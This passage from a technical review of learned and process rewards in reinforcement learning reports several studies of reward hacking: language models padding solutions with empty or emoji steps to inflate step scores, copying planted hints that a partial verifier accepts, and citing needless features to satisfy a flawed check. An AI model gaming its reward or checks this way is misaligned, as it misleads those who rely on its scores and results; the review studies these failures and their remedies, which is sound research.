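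| Tsao and colleagues, GAIL | RLPD | 200 demonstrations | Replacement | Faster than the success reward | Higher than the success reward, equal to the visitation bonus |
| *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, energy alone | Soft actor-critic | Demonstrations | Replacement | Faster early than the sparse reward | Close to the hand-written dense reward |
| *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, energy and success | Soft actor-critic | Demonstrations | Addition | Faster early than the sparse reward | Best of the rewards tested |

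## Process rewards and answer checking in language-model training

### A solution as an episode

A short program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, while judging a robot's success can require a person standing next to the robot. Researchers training language models on such problems can therefore easily consult the success oracle millions of times. Replacing the oracle matters less here than in robotics, and most experiments test whether a learned reward helps when added to the answer check.

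A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, applies the terms of reinforcement learning directly to language models. The state is the problem plus the text written so far. An action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and an episode is one complete solution. The success oracle is the *answer checker*, which gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, although checkers make mistakes. An *outcome reward model* predicts from a complete solution whether the answer is correct, so its reward is as sparse as the checker's. A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step and so provides a dense reward.

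The policy starts as a language model that can already solve some of the problems. Researchers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy's probabilities move far from those of the starting model.

### Labelling steps by sampling continuations

Training a process reward model requires labels for individual solution steps, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, generated theirs automatically, using a method from earlier work. They had a seven-billion-parameter language model write 16 solutions to each training question and kept the questions whose solutions included both right and wrong answers. The same model then wrote eight continuations from the end of each step. They labeled a step correct if any continuation reached the correct answer.

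The answer checker therefore determines every step label. The labeling is also lenient. If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the step gets a positive label with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 83% for $p = 0.2$. A positive label means that the problem is still solvable from this point, not that the step helped. An empty step such as "Step done." after correct work is likely to get a positive label, because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

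The method also takes a lot of computation. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that it needs about ten times as many samples for each step as a method that samples only complete solutions.

### Paid by the step

Gao and colleagues ran an early controlled test of these rewards with PPO. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, for up to five passes (*epochs*) through the training questions. A correct answer earned 5, and each step earned its process score, which is at most 1. Every trained model received the success reward, so the experiment tested the effect of adding process rewards to it. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems when the model always picks its most probable token (greedy) and when it samples.

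| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success and outcome model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success and raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success and normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success and normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success and step scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
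| Success and step scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success and step scores with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The outcome model made no difference, which is unsurprising because it estimates a result that the checker already gives exactly. Using the raw step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half the starting model's after one epoch.

The model had learned to write more steps. In one example, it works through a number sequence in five sensible steps that score between 0.93 and 0.98. It then adds steps of a single word or emoji, which score between 0.12 and 0.20. A hundred such steps at 0.15 each would earn 15, three times the reward for a correct answer. The total return for that solution was 146.

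Gao and colleagues confirmed the fault on solutions they had edited by hand. Adding nonsense steps at the end of a correct solution, or repeating a step in the middle, raised the return far above that of the original. Two common remedies, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty per step, could still leave some repetitive solutions with a higher return than the original.

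### Clip and Delta

Let $r_k$ be the process model's score after step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. The first repair, *Clip*, replaces each score with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a chosen threshold. If $\eta$ is 0.5, a good step at 0.95 earns 0 and an empty step at 0.12 loses 0.38. Extra steps can no longer raise the return. A reward that is never positive could in principle make the model stop too early, the termination bias described above, but the reward for a correct answer works against this.

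The second repair, *Delta*, pays each step its own score minus the next one:

$$d_k = r_k - r_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad d_{K-1} = r_{K-1}, \qquad d_K = 0$$

Without discounting, the payments from step $k$ onwards cancel in pairs:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \cdots + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

The return from step $k$ is then the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps follow.

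Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts the next step's score rather than the previous one's. Shaping with the same scores would give step $k$ a reward of $r_k - r_{k-1}$. With a final potential of 0, the rewards from step $k$ onwards would add up to $-r_{k-1}$, a baseline that can't favour one version of step $k$ over another. Under Delta they add up to $r_k$, which does depend on step $k$, so PPO can learn from it. But Delta loses shaping's guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

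Delta's reward for a step depends on the step after it, whereas policy-gradient methods assume that an action can't affect earlier rewards. The rewards over a whole solution add up to just $r_1$, but PPO's updates credit every step with its own score, so Delta affects training more than that total suggests.

Delta alone may still leave a small incentive to pad. If the answer is already settled and correct, finishing immediately gives a return of 5, while adding an empty step with a score of 0.12 before the end gives 5.12. Applying Clip first, with a threshold of 0.5, lowers the return with the empty step to 4.62. This may be why combining the two methods gave the best greedy accuracy.

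PURE, a method from 2025, gives priority to the worst step's score instead of summing the scores. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 is then worth about 0.2, and adding more steps at 0.9 doesn't improve it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the argument for PURE is that summing accumulates the process model's errors and lets the policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

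Adding the repaired scores to the success reward raised the small model's greedy accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, or 43 more correct answers on a test of 5,000 questions. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters. Averaged over all six, the gain was about 0.4 points in greedy accuracy and 1.2 points in sampled accuracy. Greedy accuracy fell slightly on one model, but sampled accuracy rose on all six. The paper gives one figure per setting, with no spread across training runs, so the individual gains could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain the consistent rise in sampled accuracy.

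The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts changed by only −0.2 to +0.4 points. The step scores therefore seem to have made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

### Training without a critic

Many later studies use GRPO, which has no critic. When the model writes a group of $G$ solutions to a problem, the advantage of solution $i$ is

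$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. As in the world-model experiments, every token in a solution gets the same advantage, and a group of eight wrong solutions teaches the model nothing about the task.

With an accurate critic, PPO can still penalise the step where a solution went wrong, even when the whole group failed. However, PPO with a learned reward has to keep four models in memory (the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic), and critics for long solutions are difficult to train. Researchers still use critics, though. Liu and colleagues describe VAPO, a variant of PPO that pre-trains the critic and adapts GAE to the length of the solution.

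Step scores let GRPO assign credit to individual steps, which PPO already does with its critic. Some of the benefit seen with GRPO may therefore disappear with PPO if the critic works.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only where GRPO has no other training signal. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH prompts, and after one epoch of ordinary GRPO it still failed every attempt on 39.9%. VeriGate leaves GRPO unchanged when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are wrong, it gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, and compares these sums across the group.

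The table shows accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. In the second row, the product of the step scores replaces the answer check.

| Reward under GRPO | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH-500, 1.5B | AMC, 1.5B | MATH-500, 7B | AMC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| Step scores only, multiplied | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 61.0% | 41.0% |
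| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | – | – |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 62.3% | 45.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 20% for the smaller model across six benchmarks. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, mostly because the model solved about ten more of the 83 AMC problems. A variant of GRPO without step scores reached 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

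Without the answer check, the smaller model did much worse. In a separate run on prompts the model still failed after an epoch of training, multiplied step scores raised the process reward quickly but barely changed correctness. The policy had learned to produce solutions that scored well on one particular process model. A second process model, which was not used in training, gave its solutions an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the model used in training.

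VeriGate's solutions scored higher with the second, independent process model, at 0.14, but only 1.6% of them were correct, about the same as with multiplied scores. Summing later scores may also reward padding solutions with extra steps again. The first step of a ten-step solution with scores of 0.5 gets 5.0, while the first step of a better four-step solution with scores of 0.9 gets 3.6. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group doesn't affect the advantages, but extra steps change only some of the sums. The gate limits this effect by ignoring the step scores as soon as one answer is correct.

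### Step scores from answers alone

Cui and colleagues avoided step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the policy and rewards each token $y_t$ by

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the problem and the text so far, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta = 0.05$. A token that $\pi_\phi$ considers twice as likely as the reference model does earns about 0.035. The logarithms add up over a solution, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the total predicts whether the answer is correct. The answer check is the only source of labels, but every token gets a score. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this type of reward model and found that adding step labels from sampled continuations did not improve it.

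PRIME adds these token rewards to the success reward. It uses PPO's clipped objective, but by default it has no critic and compares each solution's reward with the average for the others in its group, as in RLOO. Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, the average was 36.9% with the success reward alone and 41.0% with PRIME, which reached 36.8% after 80 steps. The paper's headline model, at 43.9%, trained for 592 steps, so its lead over the 240-step baseline includes the effect of longer training.

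The reward model had to be updated as the policy changed. A fixed version predicted correctness well at first but became less accurate, while versions that kept learning from new solutions improved. Pre-training the reward model on 500,000 extra examples made the results worse. Cui and colleagues suspect that a reward model better matches the policy's own solutions when it starts as a copy of the policy.

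PRIME's labels carry the same information as those of the outcome model that did not help Gao and colleagues. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues' PPO already had a critic to spread credit over the solution, while PRIME's baseline did not. Cui and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. They report that the token rewards also helped when they used PPO, and that their model worked better as a source of rewards than as a critic.

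### Process rewards for search agents

In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used standard PPO, with a critic and GAE, to train language models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. A program could check the final answers but not the search queries, which have no answer key. The team therefore fine-tuned a language model to score each turn from 0 to 1 against written principles such as relevance and consistency.

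Their normalisation combines the turn's score $\hat{r}_{p,t}$ with the outcome $r_o$, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise:

$$r_{p,t} = \hat{r}_{p,t} + r_o - 1$$

A turn with a score of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8 if the final answer is correct and −0.2 if it is wrong. No turn in a failed episode can receive a positive reward, so the agent is not rewarded for searches that look good but end in a wrong answer. The final answer also receives $r_o$ itself.

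The process reward improved results only when its scores were normalised. On three question sets, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 0.43 with the outcome reward alone, 0.38 with raw process scores added and 0.49 with normalised ones. Without normalisation, training could collapse. Results also depended on the quality of the scorer. Over seven question sets, a seven-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.376 with the outcome reward alone, 0.400 with the specially trained scorer and at most 0.349 with any of three general-purpose scorers. Even the trained scorer judged only 61% of steps correctly on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built for the purpose.

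The formula still rewards extra searches when the answer is correct. Ignoring discounting, four turns at 0.8 each plus a correct answer total 4.2, while one turn plus a correct answer totals 1.8. The agent did not exploit this. It searched more often early in training and then settled on one valid search per question.

### Process rewards in place of the answer check

Each of these successful methods kept the answer check in training. Liu and colleagues write that researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning needs process reward models, partly because a model can often derive step scores from outcomes. They also report a test from PAPO, a 2026 method that uses GRPO, in which training on process scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. PAPO itself uses the scores only to compare solutions that reach the correct answer.

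Liu and colleagues summarise work in which Sun and colleagues trained a process reward model on easier mathematics problems and used it as the reward for PPO on harder ones. The policy reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for supervised training on the full dataset and 33.0% for the best earlier reinforcement learning result. The margins are small, but they suggest that a learned reward can work on problems harder than those it was trained on.

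Another 2026 method, rePIRL, adapts inverse reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming. It alternates between updating the policy and updating a process reward model, and makes only weak assumptions about the expert. As with GAIL, a good final policy would not show that the final reward model can train a new policy.

### Gains from random rewards

A learned reward can appear to match the answer check even if it contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards.

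Random rewards do not reinforce any particular behaviour on average, so Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping that GRPO shares with PPO. With a clip range of 0.2, for example, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down, but clipping restrains only the downward pushes, because a probability can never reach 1.08. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

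Qwen 2.5 often reasons by writing code, and its accuracy rises with the share of solutions that do so. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training on uninformative rewards raised that share from about 65% to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this habit, improved little or got worse.

Later work disputes the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama but argued that Qwen had probably seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, reports that when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025,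 a competition held after the model's release.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply reduced the untrained model's accuracy, so training could raise the score just by adapting the model to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for comparing trained models with understated baselines.

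*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and carries little information about which answers are good. Another proposal is that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one slightly later, on the same stored solutions and random rewards. The outcomes differed, so solution quality can't be the whole explanation, and something in the model being trained also matters. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

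Whatever its cause, the gain from random rewards can make a learned reward look closer to correct rewards than it is. Suppose a learned reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 27 points, which is 93% of the gain from correct rewards. A random reward already provides 21.4 of those points. If the effects add up, the learned reward has provided 5.6 of the 7.7 points that depend on knowing which answers are right, or 73%.

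This problem affects addition tests less, because both policies receive the success reward and so both get any gain that comes from training itself. The most doubtful result is the near-tie in the *VeriGate* experiments, where the larger Qwen model did almost as well with step scores alone as with the answer check. The comparison includes neither the untrained model nor a random reward, so the near-tie could mean that the step scores were good or that neither reward improved the model much. Random rewards might have had little effect on this model, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found only marginal gains for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Testing the untrained model and one more GRPO run with random rewards would help show which explanation is right.

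## When learned rewards help and when they mislead

In the *VeriGate* experiments, step scores alone nearly matched the answer check for the larger model but fell far short of it for the smaller one. How well a reward works therefore also depends on the policy it trains. One obvious difference between policies is how often they succeed before training.

### How often the policy already succeeds

A sparse reward can be enough for a policy that already succeeds fairly often. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generation model to solve puzzles by showing the solution frame by frame. Maze requires a path from start to goal, and FlowFree requires paths that join pairs of coloured dots and fill the grid without crossing. After supervised training, the model solved 66.1% of the mazes and 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles. Further training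 with GRPO on the sparse success reward alone raised Maze success to 72.9% but left FlowFree near 2.4%.

With a yes-or-no reward, GRPO can learn from a group of attempts only if the group includes both successes and failures. With groups of eight attempts, and assuming puzzles within each task are equally difficult, about 96% of the Maze groups would include both, compared with 18% of the FlowFree groups.

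The dense reward for FlowFree gives up to 0.35 for keeping the given dots in place, 0.30 for connected areas of colour, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between dots, so two failed videos usually get different scores. This graded feedback helped only where success was rare. With dense rewards, the model solved 7.9% of the FlowFree puzzles and 72.2% of the mazes. Extra supervised training instead of reinforcement learning left the FlowFree success rate at 2.5%.

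Zhu and colleagues used a rule to compute the dense reward from each puzzle's known layout, so their result supports dense feedback in general, not learned rewards. A learned reward would have had to detect partial progress in the output of a model that almost never finishes, and mistakes are especially harmful there.

### False positives when success is rare

Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its episodes. A learned success detector recognises 95% of the successes and wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are successes, and 95 of those earn the reward. Of the 9,900 failures, 495 earn it too. Only 95 of the 590 rewarded episodes, or about 16%, are real successes. In general, the share is

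$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the true success rate, $d$ is the share of successes that the detector recognises and $f$ is the share of failures that it accepts. If the agent succeeded 30% of the time, 89% of the rewarded episodes would be real successes. To be as reliable at a success rate of 1%, the detector could accept only about 0.1% of failures.

The harm depends on which failures the detector accepts. If it accepts 5% of them at random, a success earns 0.95 on average and every kind of failure earns 0.05, so PPO gets a noisy reward that still favours success. If all 495 false positives instead come from one behaviour, such as holding an object just above its target, that behaviour earns 1 every time. This is slightly more than a success earns on average, and PPO encounters the behaviour about five times as often as a success. PPO will probably learn it first and then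 has no incentive to finish the task.

This difference may explain why studies disagree about which errors are worse. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that false positives did more damage than missed successes. They added a reward from a vision-language model to a sparse true reward in three exploration tasks, including Montezuma's Revenge. The model compared the agent's behaviour with written instructions and gave more reward for greater similarity. Agents trained this way often did worse than agents that received only a bonus for exploring new states.

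The errors were systematic. The similarity score was largely insensitive to the order of events, as were some of GRACE's programs on the two-door level. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for easy actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of the harder, well-timed ones that the instructions also required.

When errors are random, missed successes can instead do more harm than false ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found this when they injected random errors into the answer check for school mathematics problems. Training can't exploit an error that occurs at random, but it can reinforce a behaviour that the reward always overrates.

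Systematic errors in a learned reward can keep a robot from ever completing a task, as happened with Assemble-Nut, in which the robot has to pick up a nut and put it on a peg. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked a vision-language model at every step whether the robot had finished, and used only its answers as the reward. They trained with imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning rather than PPO, starting from a policy that copies demonstrations. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

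Tests of the detector help explain the failure. On clips from expert demonstrations, it recognised only 0.6% of the completed states, so even a perfect policy would have earned almost nothing for finishing. It also wrongly accepted 5.3% of the incomplete states, which made an unfinished state about nine times as likely to earn the reward as a finished one.

A policy that often succeeds can tolerate a worse detector. In Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, a real robot's policy practised in a world model, and the team fine-tuned it on the attempts that a vision-language model judged successful. They checked the judge on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

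| Direct yes-or-no answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 44% of the failures, but 65% of the attempts it accepted were successes because more than half of all attempts had succeeded. If only 1% of attempts had succeeded and the judge's error rates were the same, only about 1.5% of accepted attempts would be successes.

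Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which they report substantially reduced false positives. After two rounds of training, the policy's average success rate over five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. A policy fine-tuned only on real successes, without the world model, reached 75.2%. The method trains the policy to imitate accepted attempts instead of running PPO. A false positive therefore adds a bad example to the training data, but the algorithm doesn't search for similar behaviour within a round.

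### Accuracy where the policy goes

A reward can be almost perfectly accurate on its training data and still produce a useless policy. Suppose a learned reward correctly gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, except that it gives 2 for one rare behaviour that never succeeds. If that behaviour makes up 0.1% of the data, the reward's average error is only 0.002. But the policy that maximises this reward behaves that way in every episode, so it never succeeds, and the reward's average error on those episodes is 2.

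The error grew a thousandfold because the policy now produces the behaviour a thousand times as often as the data did. If a policy $\pi$ produces no behaviour more than $C$ times as often as the data, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\hat r - r|\big] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[|\hat r - r|\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ is the true one. A low error on the data is reassuring only if $C$ stays small. PPO's clipping slows the change in behaviour but doesn't limit the total change. If the overrated behaviour depends on a single choice with a probability of 0.001, raising that probability by 20% per update brings it close to 1 after 38 updates. If the behaviour is missing from the data altogether, the inequality gives no protection at all.

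Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced such a shift in a small language model. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong, so copying it earned full reward for a wrong answer. The team first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

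Accuracy is the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are right. In the starting mixture, 60% of answers were accepted and half of those were right, so accuracy was 30%. By the end, acceptance had risen to about 100%, but about 98% of accepted answers were wrong, so accuracy had fallen to about 2%. The verifier did not favour copied hints directly, since it gave them the same reward as correct answers. Moya and colleagues explain that both kinds of answer depend on the same network weights, so an update that makes accepted answers more likely can increase the wrong ones faster than the right ones. Once the wrong answers are common, they have more influence on the next update.

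Training with an accurate reward can also be too slow because the reward gives nearly the same score to everything the policy usually does. Suppose an answer can be poor, fair or excellent, and the policy gives poor and fair answers equally often but almost never gives an excellent one. The table compares two rewards.

| Reward | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance for this policy |
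|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The minimum training time is about 22 times as long for reward A, according to Razin and colleagues' bound. Many PPO programs rescale advantages, which would magnify both the small gap between poor and fair answers and the critic's errors.

The comparison changes once the policy gives fair and excellent answers equally often, because reward A now separates them clearly while reward B favours the fair ones. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward can depend on the starting policy in this way. For a simplified policy that stores a separate score for each output, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. An accuracy figure is therefore of limited value unless we know which policy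 produced the test outputs.

### Do offline scores predict training results?

Testing a reward on stored episodes takes far fewer resources than training a robot on it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) examined whether such tests predict training results. They fine-tuned vision-language models to rate the final progress of simulated robot episodes from 1 to 5 and measured the average error on held-out episodes. They then trained policies on the ratings with DSRL, the noise-steering method described earlier. Across three tasks and several versions of the reward model, the correlation between lower error and higher true success was 0.83.

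This is good evidence that the offline score is useful, though the test was favourable. The held-out episodes came from the same simulated tasks as those used to train the policy, and the reward models ranged from an unmodified base model to fully trained ones. It is harder to choose between two good models, or to predict how one will do on an unfamiliar task.

In the same experiments, policies trained on learned progress ratings did nearly as well as those trained on the true yes-or-no signal, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no signal did significantly worse. A plausible reason is that a rating of 4 instead of 5 is a small error, whereas a detector that mistakes a near miss for a success gives it full reward.

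Lee and colleagues then built a benchmark of 2,831 episodes from 14 types of real robot, with human-checked progress scores, and tested 22 vision-language models on it. No model did well across all tasks. Their own two models, with four and eight billion parameters, ranked fourth and first respectively. When a real robot was trained with rewards from the larger model, it succeeded more often than with rewards from the commercial model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than with rewards from people.

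Gumbsch and colleagues did not see the same success when they used the eight-billion-parameter model as the reward for four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut. Every policy trained on it had a success rate of zero, while policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60 to 80%. The simulated scenes looked different from the real-robot videos in the model's training data. The failures in that data may also have been too simple. Lee and colleagues made most of them by pairing a video of a success with the wrong instruction or by cutting the video short, which doesn't produce the unusual failures that arise when a policy is trained to maximise a reward.

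An accurate reward can also fail to predict success because the task itself is broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial websites and trained agents on them with PPO. A program checks the site's database at the end of each task to see whether the agent succeeded. The dense reward is computed by rule rather than learned, and measures progress towards the same conditions for success. Since both signals use the same records, researchers can easily check whether episodes with more progress reward succeed more often.

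Before repairs, 48.6% of the generated tasks were feasible. In the others, an agent might earn reward for progress but be unable to finish because a button or workflow step was missing. Progress scores could therefore correlate poorly with success even if every score were correct. Automated checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%, and PPO produced stronger policies on the repaired sites.

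### An exact test of flawed rewards

Arunkumar and colleagues devised a task where a program can compute the true quality of every answer, including the reasons given. A language model reads a request to an access-control system, states whether the system allows or blocks it, and cites the features of the request that determined the decision. The ten features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The exact reward is highest when the model cites all the relevant features and no others.

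In each run, the team trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either this reward or a flawed version of it. They used a simple policy-gradient method with group-relative advantages, as in GRPO. Before training, they measured each reward's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. Every run started at a true score of 0.731. Where the table has two final scores, they come from two seeds.

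| Training reward | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
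| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency check led to reward hacking. Citing extra features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model cited more of them. Similarly, models trained on raw step scores in mathematics added empty steps. In one run, the flawed reward ended at 0.940 on held-out cases while the true score fell to 0.667.

The reward that checked only the decision did less damage than its selection error suggests because it soon stopped providing a training signal. Nearly every answer had the right decision, so all the answers in a group got the same reward, which left 137 of the 150 training steps without a signal. This is the opposite of the FlowFree problem but has the same effect.

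The size of a reward's error mattered much less than the error's effect on rankings. One reward used an outdated copy of the access rules, and by the end of training its scores were more than 0.3 too low on average. Models trained on it still reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as those trained on the exact reward. This reward would have rated poorly on Lee and colleagues' measure, the average absolute error.

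For their first set of experiments, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the approximate formula

$$\text{loss in true score} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that give any signal. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for rewards that scored answers too high on average and 0.77 for rewards that scored them too low. A generous reward with a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in 55% of steps would thus cost about 0.20. Errors in the generous direction did more harm because they gave the model something to exploit.

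These coefficients did not hold when the team repeated the experiments with different software, models and settings. The sufficiency check still lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and in seven of them the loss was clearly larger than expected by chance. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Researchers can therefore use an offline ranking test as a warning that a reward will mislead a policy, but they can't yet use it to predict by how much.

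### Which remedies work

Retraining a policy on its own failures can work very well, provided something other than the reward identifies them. Moya and colleagues prove that one can't tell from the prompts, answers and verifier scores recorded in training whether any accepted answers are wrong. In their digit task, they therefore audited accepted answers against the truth and changed the policy update to make the exposed errors less likely. The final model answered 97.2% of test questions correctly when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Most errors in this task were copied hints, so a task with more varied errors would probably need more audits.

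The world model in *VLAW* also benefited from failures. When Guo and colleagues trained it only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of 20 test clips where the real robot had failed. After they added real outcomes from the robot's own attempts, including failures, it did so in only one, but it missed four of 30 real successes instead of two.

A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more successes. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) first used a threshold of 0.9 for a success classifier trained on ten expert demonstrations, but almost no attempts passed, so it used 0.5 for reinforcement learning. The classifier also scanned each attempt in short segments and accepted the whole attempt if any segment passed. This makes a low threshold riskier because each segment adds another chance of a false positive. If each of 50 segments had an independent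 1% chance of a false positive, a failed attempt would have a 39% chance of being accepted.

Gumbsch and colleagues made their detector stricter by having a second vision-language model reword its instructions. They kept changes that improved a score in which avoiding false positives counted 100 times as much as recognising successes. On expert clips from a can-moving task, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. On Assemble-Nut, false positives fell from 5.3% to zero and recognition rose to 14.9%.

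A detector that misses most successes can still be useful if it never accepts a failure. If such a detector recognizes 14.9% of successes, an agent that succeeds in 1% of episodes gets a reward about once every 670 episodes, but only for real successes. The new instructions improved policy training across the simulated tasks. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, success rates were similar to those with the true reward. But the clips for each Meta-World task came from only three demonstrations, at most 300 clips in all, which is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. The clips also show only correct attempts that are still unfinished, so they can't be used to test whether the detector accepts other kinds of failure.

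Bounding the reward helps when an error could otherwise produce a very large score. In the earlier example, capping the learned reward at 1 would stop the overrated behaviour from earning more than success, although it would still earn as much. A bound doesn't help in the digit task, where the verifier's reward was already 0 or 1. Limiting each step's reward also doesn't limit the total for an episode, so it can't prevent survival bias.

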